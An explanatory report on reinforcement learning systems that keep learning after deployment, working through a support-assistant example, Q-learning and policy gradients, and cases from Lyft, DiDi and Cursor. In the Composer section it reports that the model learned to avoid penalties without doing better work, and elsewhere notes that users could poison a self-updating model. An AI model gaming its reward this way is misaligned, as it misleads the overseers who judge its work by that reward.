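# Reinforcement learning policies that keep learning after deployment: how reward changes their quality, and why they are hard to bound or test

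## Rewards, values and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The system is called the agent, and whatever it interacts with is called the environment. After each action the agent receives a single number, the reward, and the goal of learning is to maximize the total. Unlike the training set in supervised learning, which supplies the correct response for every example, a reward only scores the action the agent took and does not show whether another action would have been better. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to build programs that beat champions at Go and at the video game Dota 2, and to steer high-altitude balloons.

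In those cases, the system finished learning before it went into use. Other systems keep learning from rewards after release, so the rule by which they act keeps changing while people rely on it. Explaining what changes, and in which direction reward changes it, requires a few formal definitions. The standard source for these is the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) by Sutton and Barto.

### The decision process

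The usual model is the Markov decision process, in which time runs in discrete steps. At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and takes one of the available actions. The environment then returns a reward and a new state. The transition function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ with reward r. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines the model by five items: the states, the actions, the transition probabilities, the rewards, and a discount factor that sets the weight given to later rewards.

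"Markov" means that the state must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Sutton and Barto treat this as a restriction on how the state is described, not on the world. For example, if it matters that a customer has already complained twice, the state should include the number of complaints. They also place the calculation of reward outside the agent, even when it runs on the same machine, because the reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. The model also assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed over time, but Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, point out that this assumption rarely holds in deployment.

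A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of taking action a in state s. It is enough to determine how the agent behaves at a given moment. A learning rule is a separate procedure that turns experience into a new policy.

The rest of this report uses the example of a company's support assistant. Of the requests it receives, 80% are easy and 20% are hard. The assistant can tell which is which, so the state is the type of request. It can either answer or ask the user to clarify. Answering ends the conversation and solves 95% of easy requests and 40% of hard ones, with a reward of +1 if the request is solved and −1 if it isn't. Asking for clarification gives a reward of 0. The user then returns with an easy request with probability p, and otherwise leaves, which ends the conversation without a penalty. The discount factor is 0.9.

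### Return, value and advantage

The agent's objective is the return, the sum of the rewards that follow a given moment, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later is worth nine tenths of an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10. Without discounting, that sum would be infinite, which is one reason to discount in tasks with no natural end. The support conversations do end, so their returns are short sums. If the assistant asks a question (reward 0), the user comes back, and the answer then solves the request (reward 1), the return is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

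Returns vary by chance, so values are defined as averages. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Both depend on the policy as well as the state. Sutton and Barto show this on a grid of 25 cells, in which an agent moves one cell at a time and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from one special cell gives a reward of 10 and takes the agent to the bottom of the grid. For a policy that moves at random, with γ = 0.9, that cell has a value of 8.8, less than the immediate reward, because the agent lands where it is likely to hit the edge. For the best policy, the same cell has a value of 24.4 because the agent chooses better moves afterwards.

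The return has a convenient property: it equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next step. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γV(s′)]

The outer sum runs over actions, and the inner sum runs over next states and rewards. The value of a state is the reward on the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy may take and the ways the environment may respond. The same equation without the outer sum gives Q(s, a), because the action is already fixed.

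For the support assistant the calculation fits in a few lines. Suppose the policy answers easy requests. The conversation ends there, so no future value enters, and

V(easy) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9.

Answering a hard request works the same way:

Q(hard, answer) = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × (−1) = −0.2.

Asking earns nothing at once, but leads with probability p to a state worth 0.9:

Q(hard, ask) = 0 + 0.9 × [p × 0.9 + (1 − p) × 0] = 0.81p.

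| Request | Action | What follows | Action value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Answer | Solved in 95% of cases | 0.9 |
| Easy | Ask | User returns with probability p | 0.81p |
| Hard | Answer | Solved in 40% of cases | −0.2 |
| Hard | Ask | User returns with probability p | 0.81p |

On easy requests, answering has the higher expected return, because asking returns 0.81p, which is always less than 0.9. On hard requests, asking has the higher expected return for every p. Even at p = 0, where every user who receives a clarifying question leaves, asking returns 0, while answering returns −0.2 on average. The share of hard requests doesn't change either comparison, but it does affect the average return over all conversations, which is 0.68 for an assistant that answers everything and 0.72 + 0.162p for one that asks whenever the request is hard.

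The learning rules are easier to read in terms of an action's advantage, which is the action's value minus the state's value: A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). *Towards an Unified Structure for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduces advantage as a property relative to the current policy. V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy takes each action, so an action with a positive advantage does better than the policy's average in that state. Suppose p is 0.5 and the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to ask or answer on hard requests. Asking then has a value of 0.405 and answering a value of −0.2, so the state's value is their average, 0.1025. The advantage is about +0.30 for asking and about −0.30 for answering. If the assistant comes to ask every time, the value of asking is still 0.405, but its advantage falls to zero because the state's value is now also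 0.405.

In a finite decision process, at least one policy is at least as good as every other in every state. An agent that knew the action values of such an optimal policy could act optimally without planning, by picking the highest-valued action in each state. In principle, solving the Bellman equations gives these values, but this requires exact transition probabilities and enough computing power, and backgammon has about 10²⁰ states. Practical systems therefore estimate the values from experience.

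### How reward changes a policy

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps an estimate of Q for every pair of state and action and corrects one of them after each step:

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + γ max Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

S is the current state, A the action taken in it, R the reward received, and S′ the next state. The maximum is over the actions available in S′. The part in brackets is the error, which is the reward plus the best estimated value of what comes next, minus the old estimate. The step size α (alpha) sets how much of the error to correct.

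Suppose α is 0.1, the estimate for answering easy requests is already 0.9, and both estimates for hard requests start at 0. The assistant answers a hard request and solves it. The error is 1 − 0 = 1, so the estimate for answering rises to 0.1. It answers the next hard request and fails. The error is −1 − 0.1 = −1.1, so the estimate falls to −0.01, below the estimate for asking, which is still 0. If the assistant always takes the action with the highest estimate, this single update switches its behaviour on all hard requests from answering to asking. It asks on the next hard request, and the user returns with an easy one. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the estimate for asking moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.081. The next user leaves, so the target is 0 and the estimate falls to about 0.073. Over many conversations, the estimate will hover around 0.81p without anyone having to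 supply p.

If the step size shrinks in a suitable way and every state-action pair keeps getting updates, the estimates converge with probability 1 to the optimal action values. If the step size stays above zero, the estimates no longer converge in this way, but Sutton and Barto observe that a simple noughts-and-crosses program can then also play well against opponents who slowly change how they play.

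The maximum in the formula can make Q-learning overestimate an action's value. The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be above the highest true value, so early in learning an action can look good merely because it leads to a state with many uncertain options. In a demonstration by Sutton and Barto, one action ends the episode with a reward of 0, and the other leads to a choice among many gambles that lose 0.1 on average. At first, Q-learning chooses the action that leads to the gambles far more often than the one that ends the episode.

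Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has numerical parameters θ (theta), which in a large system are the weights of a neural network, and each update shifts them so that actions followed by good returns become more probable. A basic version, REINFORCE with a baseline, uses the update

θ ← θ + α (G − b(S)) ∇ ln π(A|S, θ).

The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the action just taken more likely, and it is larger for actions the policy seldom takes. Without that correction, frequent actions would gain ground simply by receiving more updates. The factor in the middle compares the return with a baseline b(S), usually an estimate of the state's value. A return above the baseline makes the action more likely next time and a return below it makes the action less likely. (With discounting, the textbook version also multiplies the step by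 γ once for each time step already past; on the opening request of a conversation this changes nothing.)

Suppose the assistant has a single parameter θ for hard requests and asks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), which is 50% at θ = 0. It starts there, with p = 0.5, a baseline of 0.1025 and α = 0.1. If the assistant asks, the user comes back and the answer solves the request, the return is 0.9. The update to θ is 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.1025) × 0.5, or about 0.04, which raises the probability of asking from 50% to 51%. If the user leaves instead, the return of 0 is slightly below the baseline, and the probability falls to 49.9%. If the assistant answers without asking and fails, the probability of asking rises to 51.4%.

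A single update can therefore move the policy in either direction, and only the average update has a reliable direction. If x is the current probability of asking, the average step is α x(1 − x)(0.81p + 0.2), which is positive for every p. Sutton and Barto give the general result that the expected update points in the direction of increasing performance, meaning expected return, and that a small enough step size assures an improvement in expectation. The baseline leaves the average update unchanged and can greatly reduce the scatter around it. Actor–critic methods replace the full return with the next reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Subtracting the baseline from this sum gives a one-step estimate of the advantage, which lets the agent learn during a conversation without waiting for the end.

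### Exploration and on-policy data

An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate learns nothing about the others. Suppose the Q-learning assistant has settled on asking, and the company then improves its help pages so that answers solve 90% of hard requests. Answering would now be worth 0.8, about twice as much as asking at p = 0.5, but the assistant's estimate for answering stays at −0.01 until it tries answering again. Exploration means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. A common method, ε-greedy, takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the assistant would take the action with the lower estimate in 5% of cases. Policy-gradient methods usually don't need a separate way to explore while they learn, because the policy is itself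 a set of probabilities for choosing actions.

Exploration reduces the reward an agent collects, by an amount that depends on what the agent has learned. In another of Sutton and Barto's grids, the shortest path to the goal runs along a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1 and a fall gives −100. Q-learning learns values that are correct for an agent that never explores, so it follows the shortest path and occasionally falls off when it makes a random move. A related rule, Sarsa, replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is random. It learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward while learning.

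Sarsa is on-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the policy producing the data. Q-learning is off-policy. It can learn about the best policy from data that a different policy generated, as long as the data keep covering all the actions.

The policy-gradient update above is also on-policy. Its average is correct only if each action appears in the data as often as the current policy would take it. Suppose, with p = 0.5, that the assistant recorded its conversations while asking on half of the hard requests and now asks on 90%. With the state's new value as the baseline, the average step would be 0.054 times α on fresh data and 0.248 times α on the old records. The second step is more than four times as large as it should be because the old records contain five times as many plain answers as the new policy would produce. A poor baseline makes the error worse. Setting b = −0.5 is harmless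 on fresh data, but on the old records it reverses the sign of the average step and pushes the assistant away from asking.

Reweighting each record by how much more or less likely its action has become can correct for the mismatch, but the estimates grow noisy when the policies differ greatly. The other remedy is to collect new data after every update. Behdin and colleagues describe a commercial example, the code-completion system Cursor Tab, which learns by policy gradient from developers' responses to its suggestions. Each update makes the earlier interactions stale for estimating the next one, so the operators release a new version, gather responses and update again every one and a half to two hours.

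## What it means to keep learning after deployment

Cursor Tab gets a new policy about every two hours. The learning rule, which is the procedure that turns developers' responses into new weights, carries over from one release to the next. Distinguishing the policy from the learning rule helps answer whether a product "keeps learning". A product's behaviour can change while its weights stay fixed, and its weights can change either because the system updates them or because an engineer decides to retrain it.

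### Four arrangements after release

Before the company releases its trained support assistant, it can freeze the policy, so that the same observations lead to the same action probabilities for as long as the assistant is in use. If the assistant asks for clarification on every hard request when it is released, it will keep doing so. A frozen policy is sometimes good enough. For example, Behdin and colleagues note that a checkers program that has provably solved the game won't win more often by learning.

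The company can also keep the weights fixed and change what the assistant reads. The assistant might save a note that the new billing page answers most refund questions, and look it up when the next refund request arrives. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, the chatbot Claude remembers its users by storing information from chats in a separate database that it can consult like an attached file. Long context windows, which let a model take in more text at once, and retrieval from outside documents serve a similar purpose.

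Periodic retraining changes the weights only when people decide to do it. Engineers train a new version on the accumulated records, release it, and leave it alone until the next round. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023) describes this as the typical arrangement for reinforcement learning in ride-hailing, where a company trains on historical trips and then uses the result unchanged for, say, a week.

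Finally, the company can leave the learning rule switched on. Each conversation or batch of conversations then changes the weights automatically.

Real designs mix these arrangements. Google's Titans architecture, which Transformer also describes, combines a large model whose weights stay fixed with a small memory module that updates its own weights when something surprising happens. If engineers retrain a model every two hours instead of every six months, retraining becomes hard to distinguish from continual updating. A label is therefore less informative than knowing which parts of a system change, what triggers the change, and whether anyone checks the result before it reaches users.

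### A definition, and what it depends on

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines continual reinforcement learning as a kind of problem rather than a kind of product. A reinforcement learning problem is continual if "the best agents never stop learning". Making this precise requires a more general model of the environment than the Markov decision process, and a definition of what it means for an agent to stop learning.

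In the model, which Behdin and colleagues call the history process, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, takes another action, and so on. The full record up to time t is the history:

hₜ = a₀o₁a₁o₂ … aₜ₋₁oₜ

An environment is a function e(o | h, a), which gives the probability of the next observation after history h and action a. An agent is a function λ(a | h), which gives the probability of each action after history h. The reward depends on the latest action and observation.

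A history only grows, so an agent never has the same history twice. If the same user sends the assistant the same hard request on Monday and Friday, the assistant's history on Friday also includes its Monday answer and everything that has happened since. The formalism drops the assumption that an agent can return to a situation, or reset it, and try something else. It still covers Markov decision processes, as the special case in which the past affects the future only through the current state.

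Dropping that assumption can remove convergence guarantees. Behdin and colleagues point out that the standard results depend on the Markov property. Q-learning loses its guarantee if the agent's "state" is only a summary of a history that never repeats, because the values it learns are then approximations.

In this model, learning is a choice among a set of policies, such as all possible settings of a neural network's weights. After each history, a learning rule σ selects one policy from the set, and the agent acts as that policy would. An agent stops learning if, after some history that can occur, it acts forever as a single policy in the set would. If no such history exists, the agent is a continual learner. A problem is continual if all the best-performing agents available to the designer are continual learners.

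The support assistant handles two types of request and can take two actions, so it has four deterministic policies. As long as the solution rates and the share of returning users stay fixed, the best policy is to answer easy requests and ask about hard ones. An agent that has found this policy can stop learning, so the problem is not continual.

Now suppose that the help pages go out of date and the company repairs them at unpredictable times, months apart, and that the assistant can't see whether they are current. While the pages are current, answers solve 90% of hard requests, so answering is best. While they are out of date, answers solve only 40%, so asking is best. The problem is continual relative to the four policies, because none of them is best throughout and an agent that switches between them based on recent results can beat all four.

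With a larger set of policies, the same behavior may no longer count as learning. Suppose the set includes a policy that reads the last fifty results, answers hard requests if recent answers have mostly succeeded, asks otherwise, and occasionally tries the other action. Because this one policy does all the switching, an agent that settles on it has stopped learning by the definition, although users would notice no difference. Abel and colleagues prove that every continual problem stops being one under some other choice of policy set, except where the available agents consist only of the original set and the best agents.

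They don't think this makes the definition meaningless. They conjecture that any definition built on "learning" and "convergence" needs some reference set. They also argue that engineers can't choose the set at will, because memory and computing power limit the network they can use, and the obvious set is then that network's possible weights. The argument is convincing for a network with a fixed design, but less so for a language model that keeps notes. A model with fixed weights and growing notes has stopped learning if the set contains only weights, but is still learning if every combination of weights and notes counts as a separate policy.

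Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a simulated environment that switches at random among ten decision processes, with a probability of 0.001 at each step. Each process has its own best policy, and the agent's observations don't reveal which process is active. Over 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant step size earned a higher average reward than an otherwise identical agent whose step size shrank to zero. They call this conclusion "unsurprising", which is fair because they built the environment so that no fixed policy in the set could be best. It is less clear whether real systems also favor agents that keep learning. Abel and colleagues prove that whether an agent ever settles is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every agent, environment and policy set.

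### The argument for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues argue that a large class of deployed systems faces continual problems in this sense. They call the class "measurable deployment" and define it by two premises.

One premise is Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024), that the real world is more complex than any agent in it can represent. Even if the best policy would fit into the network, limits on time, data and computing power can keep the agent from learning it. In either case, no policy within practical reach is best in every situation the agent will meet. Larger networks might weaken this premise over time, so *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski and colleagues, 2025) recasts the hypothesis to hold for an agent of any capacity, because the agent is part of its environment.

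The other premise is that the agent still receives a trustworthy reward after release. Ride-hailing companies, for example, see which trips drivers complete, and makers of coding tools see which suggestions developers accept. Behdin and colleagues conclude that the best agents in such settings never stop learning, and that companies lose potential performance by freezing their policies.

The support assistant shows how much a company might give up by freezing a policy. Suppose again that p = 0.5, and that the company permanently raises the solution rate for hard requests to 90%. A frozen assistant keeps asking, and its average return stays at 0.80, although the best policy would now earn 0.88. An ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 would find the better action and earn about 0.86. Before the improvement, the same learner would have earned only about 0.77, because its random actions would have lowered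 its return without helping it learn anything useful. Ignoring the time it needs to notice the change, the learner earns more overall than the frozen assistant if more than about a third of all conversations take place after the improvement.

This also shows that the conclusion doesn't quite follow from the two premises. An agent can be much too simple for its world and still have nothing to gain from more learning. "Easy" and "hard" are a crude summary of what thousands of users want, but if requests arrive independently from a fixed mix, the best of the four policies today will still be the best in ten years. Further learning helps only if past results contain information about what comes next that the current policy doesn't already use.

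That can happen even if the world doesn't change. Behdin and colleagues cite work from 2007 by Sutton, Koop and Silver, in which an agent that kept adjusting did better in an unchanging environment than one that converged, because its observations left out part of the state. For the most part, though, their argument relies on change. They list four sources of non-stationarity after release:

- The agent's own actions alter what it meets later. A recommendation system that keeps suggesting one kind of content shifts its users' preferences, and markets respond to automated trading strategies.
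- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons, ageing hardware or new regulations. Some of these changes come in cycles and others follow no pattern.
- Goals change. Stakeholders revise their priorities or add safety constraints, so the reward changes even if the environment behaves as before.
- Situations arise that lay outside everything the agent met in training. The most dangerous are rare events with very large losses, which an agent may treat as impossible.

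Changing goals fit the argument for continued learning less well than the rest. As Behdin and colleagues acknowledge, people often impose these changes, and someone then has to rewrite the reward before the agent can adapt. The argument is simplest for a changing environment. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, early checkpoints lost the ability to raise the pendulum, while a policy that kept updating did not.

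### Objections and replies

Companies that retrain regularly can argue that their systems already adapt. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is formally a learning rule, and that it can amount to continual learning if the system itself triggers it. They object to having people trigger it, because this limits the timing and direction of each update to what people know. The disagreement is therefore narrower than a choice between frozen and continual systems. They advise practitioners to ask whether the system still receives a reward, whether it gets worse without intervention, and whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient. They conclude that a fixed policy gives up performance only if all three conditions hold. A system that does well with cheap weekly retraining would not meet this test.

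It's also possible that good enough training makes later learning unnecessary. Behdin and colleagues reply that training gives the agent a head start but covers only the conditions the agent met in a finite training phase. A more ambitious version of the objection is that language models could do their later learning in the context window. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* notes that new employees may take six months to become productive, and suggests that perhaps a model could hold six months of experience in its context without changing its weights. Patel thinks this won't scale, because the stored material keeps growing, whereas learning in the weights compresses it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, expects the continued scaling of present systems to produce something indistinguishable from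 the way people learn. Behdin and colleagues leave open whether a finite context is enough for a model to explore and to trace results back to the actions that caused them.

Safety is another reason to freeze a policy, because engineers can test a fixed policy at length, list the ways it fails, and measure its limits before release. The counterargument is that the world changes, so a fixed policy either degrades or needs people to step in, and both carry risks. Freezing a policy is therefore not safe by default, but this doesn't show that continual learning is safer. Behdin and colleagues don't compare failures under the two approaches, and they advise operators to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learner behaves unexpectedly.

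Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) test such a fallback in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*. In one simulation, an agent learns when to send a duplicate of a slow request to a second server while the workload keeps changing. Without a safeguard, the agent's experiments could drive up the longest response times without limit. A monitor that switched to a fixed default policy in unsafe conditions kept response times bounded. The agent still forgot what it had learned about an earlier workload by the time that workload returned, which shows that an agent that never stops updating can lose abilities as well as gain them. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for each workload.

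All of this assumes that the agent gets a reliable reward after deployment. Behdin and colleagues mention a robot vacuum cleaner that is surrounded by instruments in the factory but gets only sporadic feedback in a home. They also mention that a worn sensor can give false readings, which can corrupt what the agent learns. They restrict their position to settings where a reward "exists and can be trusted", so they don't claim to solve these cases. Their examples of reliable feedback are click-through rates, revenue and acceptance rates.

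The last of these examples is doubtful. GitHub's *The road to better completions* recounts that the company first optimized its coding assistant, Copilot, for the highest possible acceptance rate. It then realized that focusing heavily on this rate could favour many short, simple suggestions, and it added other measures, such as how many of the accepted characters stay in the code. An acceptance rate can accurately record what developers accepted and still be a poor guide to what helps them. The argument for never stopping needs a reward that is both accurate and a good guide to what helps users, and being "measurable" guarantees only accuracy.

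### Lyft's driver matching

Every few seconds, the American ride-hailing company Lyft matches open ride requests with available drivers in an area. Each possible pair of rider and driver has a weight, and an optimization algorithm chooses the set of pairs with the highest total weight. Since 2021, a reinforcement learning system has supplied the weights.

Azagirre and colleagues model each driver as an agent. The state is the driver's place and time, together with supply and demand nearby. The action is to serve a particular request or to stay idle, and the reward is the fare in dollars, or zero for staying idle. The state value V(s) is then the money that a driver in that state can expect to earn over the following hours. The weight of a match is the advantage of the trip:

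Δ(s, a) = r + (1 − c)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, c the probability of a cancellation, d the duration of the trip, and s′ the driver's state at the destination.

In an example from Azagirre and colleagues, a driver in Oakland at 7 am can expect to earn $225. Suppose a trip to San Francisco pays $45 and the driver can expect to earn another $210 afterward. If we ignore discounting and cancellations, the trip's advantage is 45 + 210 − 225 = $30. A rule based only on fares would instead select a $60 trip to a quiet suburb, even though its advantage is −$15 because the driver can expect to earn only $150 afterward.

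After each match, the system corrects the value of the state the driver was in:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γᵈV(s′) − V(s)]

With a step size of 0.1, the trip to San Francisco raises the value for Oakland from $225 to $228. An idle driver earns zero reward, so the value of the driver's location falls slightly every four seconds. The system logs an interaction, computes the reward, updates the values and uses them in the next round of matching, all within seconds and without anyone approving a checkpoint. The values come from a fairly simple formula based on map squares and times of day, because Azagirre and colleagues considered deep neural networks too opaque to use in real time for such a critical component. In Miami, during the week of New Year's Eve, demand rose and drivers were scarce. The estimated values rose above the previous week's and returned to a similar level a few days later.

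*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a matching algorithm at the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi that, like Lyft's, learns in real time. Although the reward was based on money, DiDi's engineers still had to decide what should count as reward. They replaced each fare with a running average for the area, because dynamic pricing and marketing incentives change fares temporarily. They also couldn't find out quickly enough which trips drivers and passengers had cancelled, so the algorithm's updates use a predicted probability that the trip will be completed, from a model trained on historical data.

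### Cursor's two loops

The post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, Jackson and Kravtsov, 2025) explains how Cursor trains its code-completion model. The model runs whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, and it handles over 400 million requests a day. Each time, it either shows a suggestion or shows nothing. Cursor logs whether the developer accepts the suggestion and uses the response to compute the reward for the next update.

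In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion counts 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If the chance of acceptance is q, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75q − 0.25(1 − q) = q − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when q is above 25%. The threshold is a decision by Cursor's engineers about how much annoyance a useful suggestion justifies, namely three rejections for each acceptance. The real reward also takes into account the size of the suggestion and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

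Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks, learns in a slower loop. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards, and uses these to adjust all the model's weights. The new version may be worse than the old one in unexpected ways, so it has to pass a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, before release. The reward itself still needs attention. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer also learned to avoid penalties without doing better work, and that they had to correct the reward.

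At Lyft, the policy can differ from one round of matching to the next. At Cursor, each policy users deal with stays fixed for a few hours, and the learning takes place between releases. This lets engineers hold back a bad update to Composer, but it also means that Composer isn't quite the self-directed learner that Behdin and colleagues have in mind.

### What the reported gains show

All the performance figures come from the companies or their staff.

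| System | Source | Reported result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft matching | Azagirre and colleagues | Requests without an available driver −13%, cancellations by riders −3%, five-star ratings +1%, over $30 million in extra revenue a year | Hours with the learning system on and off |
| DiDi dispatch | Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues | Total driver income up by over 1.3% | A/B tests in several cities |
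| Cursor Tab | Jain | 21% fewer suggestions, 28% higher acceptance rate | Previous Tab model |
| Cursor Composer | Jackson and colleagues | Edits that stay in the code +2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups −3.13%, response delay −10.3% | A/B test |

Lyft's figures are the best supported. Azagirre and colleagues, all but one of them current or former Lyft staff, ran experiments across the company's markets and reported measures other than the reward, such as cancellations and ratings. The revenue figure is less direct, because Lyft used internal estimation models to extrapolate from the experiments to a full year.

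Cursor Tab's new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If developers had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions before, the new model would show 79 and they would still accept about 25, while rejections would fall from 75 to 54. The improvement comes almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted suggestions, which helps developers concentrate but is a smaller gain than "28% higher acceptance" suggests. For Composer, Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, which matters for changes as small as 2% or 3%.

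Behdin and colleagues present Lyft and Cursor Tab as successes of continual learning. The results show that a system can learn from its users while serving them, and that this can improve the product. They don't show whether it helps to keep learning indefinitely, because none of the comparisons is with the same system with learning switched off at release. In Lyft's experiments, the alternative was a matching algorithm that didn't consider drivers' future earnings at all. Some of the gain may therefore come from accounting for those earnings, which values learned once a week from historical trips would also make possible. The direct comparisons between continuing to learn and stopping come from the simulations with ten switching tasks and a rusting pendulum, whose designers built in the change that makes a fixed policy fail.

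### Language models in late 2026

Cursor is unusual among makers of large language models. Jain wrote in September 2025 that most other providers train on static datasets or use paid labellers, and release a new model every few months. A few months later, Transformer reported that developers freeze a frontier model's weights when they deploy it, so telling a chatbot it did a good job doesn't change them. In June 2026, Patel complained that the most useful information emerges only when people use the models, and that it doesn't get into the weights. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, available in October 2026, the two describe models that stop learning as the problem their new company, Oak Lab, intends to solve.

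These accounts agree, and they support the cautious conclusion that in late 2026 large language models still normally ship with fixed weights and adapt between releases mainly through their memory, their context and the documents they retrieve. The conclusion is cautious because the accounts are not a survey, Patel, Sutton and Javed are arguing for a change, and a developer could update a model continually without announcing it.

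Transformer gives two reasons for this caution. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting. And if a model updated itself after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily train it to produce racist output.

Ordinary conversations also come without a reward. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, write that developers typically discard them, and propose a way to extract a learning signal from the user's next message. After the model has given its response y to a conversation x, and the user has replied with o, the method computes for each token yᵢ of the response

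Aᵢ = log [π(yᵢ | x, o, y₍<ᵢ₎) / π(yᵢ | x, y₍<ᵢ₎)],

where y₍<ᵢ₎ stands for the tokens before it. This compares how probable the token is once the model has seen the reply with how probable it was before. If a user asked for a yes or no, received a full sentence and complained, the superfluous words become less probable in hindsight. Their Aᵢ is negative, and a policy-gradient update that uses Aᵢ as the advantage makes such words rarer in future.

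Kleine Buening and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B on 14,000 logged conversations. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, and from 83.9 to 85.0 on a test of following instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved on both tests but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. These runs used old logs of other models' conversations, so they were closer to periodic retraining than to learning in use. The researchers used simulated users to test continual adaptation to individuals.

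## Quality change and its causes

In the experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues, the same training made Qwen3-4B better at following instructions and worse at difficult mathematics and coding. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the model's users need, and the reward is the learning rule's only source of information about those needs. Evaluating a system that keeps learning therefore requires a measure separate from the reward and a way to trace changes in that measure to their causes.

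### A measure apart from the reward

Quality is how well a system meets its stated requirements. Suppose the support company wants its users' requests solved, and let q be 1 if a conversation ends with the request solved and 0 otherwise. An assistant that answers everything has an expected q of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40, or 84%. One that asks about hard requests has an expected q of 76% + 19% × p, where p is again the probability that a user returns.

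| Policy | Solved | Wrong answer | User leaves | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 84.0% | 16.0% | 0% | 0.68 |
| Asks on hard requests, half return | 85.5% | 4.5% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| Asks on hard requests, a fifth return | 79.8% | 4.2% | 16.0% | 0.75 |

Learning to ask raises the reward at both return rates but raises quality only at the higher one. Asking solves 95% × p of the hard requests, where p is the return rate, and answering solves 40%, so the two policies solve the same share when p is about 42%.

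The reward and q differ because the reward subtracts 1 for a wrong answer and nothing when a user leaves, whereas q counts both as failures. This is a milder problem than reward hacking, since the assistant has found no loophole. A company that worries mainly about wrong answers could prefer the last row of the table to the first, because wrong answers fall from 16% to about 4%. Whether quality rose or fell therefore depends on the choice of q.

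ISO/IEC 25059, an international quality model for AI systems, offers some help with the choice by giving organisations a set of characteristics to check their requirements against. One is functional adaptability, which is roughly how accurately a system can take information from data, or from the results of its earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. The contents list in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024), a preview of the identical European edition, shows separate clauses for functional adaptability, functional correctness and robustness. The first edition, published in June 2023, was still current in June 2026, when ISO's catalogue listed a second edition as a draft at the close of voting.

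If adaptability is a quality in itself, a learning assistant can be better than a frozen one that solves the same share of requests. It can also lose quality by becoming worse at learning, even before that share changes.

A quality change is a difference in expected q between two times, with q defined the same way at both. The definition uses the expected value because measured rates fluctuate. With 1,000 conversations under each policy, the standard error of the difference between 84% and 85.5% is about 1.6 points, which is larger than the 1.5-point difference.

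### Separating the policy from the environment

Let J(π, e) be the expected q when policy π works in environment e. Yesterday's policy and environment are π₀ and e₀, and today's are π₁ and e₁. Adding and subtracting the result that the old policy would get today splits any change into two parts:

J(π₁, e₁) − J(π₀, e₀) = [J(π₁, e₁) − J(π₀, e₁)] + [J(π₀, e₁) − J(π₀, e₀)]

The first bracket, the policy part, compares the new policy with the old one in today's environment, and it is the only part that comes from learning. The second, the environment part, compares today's environment with yesterday's under the old policy.

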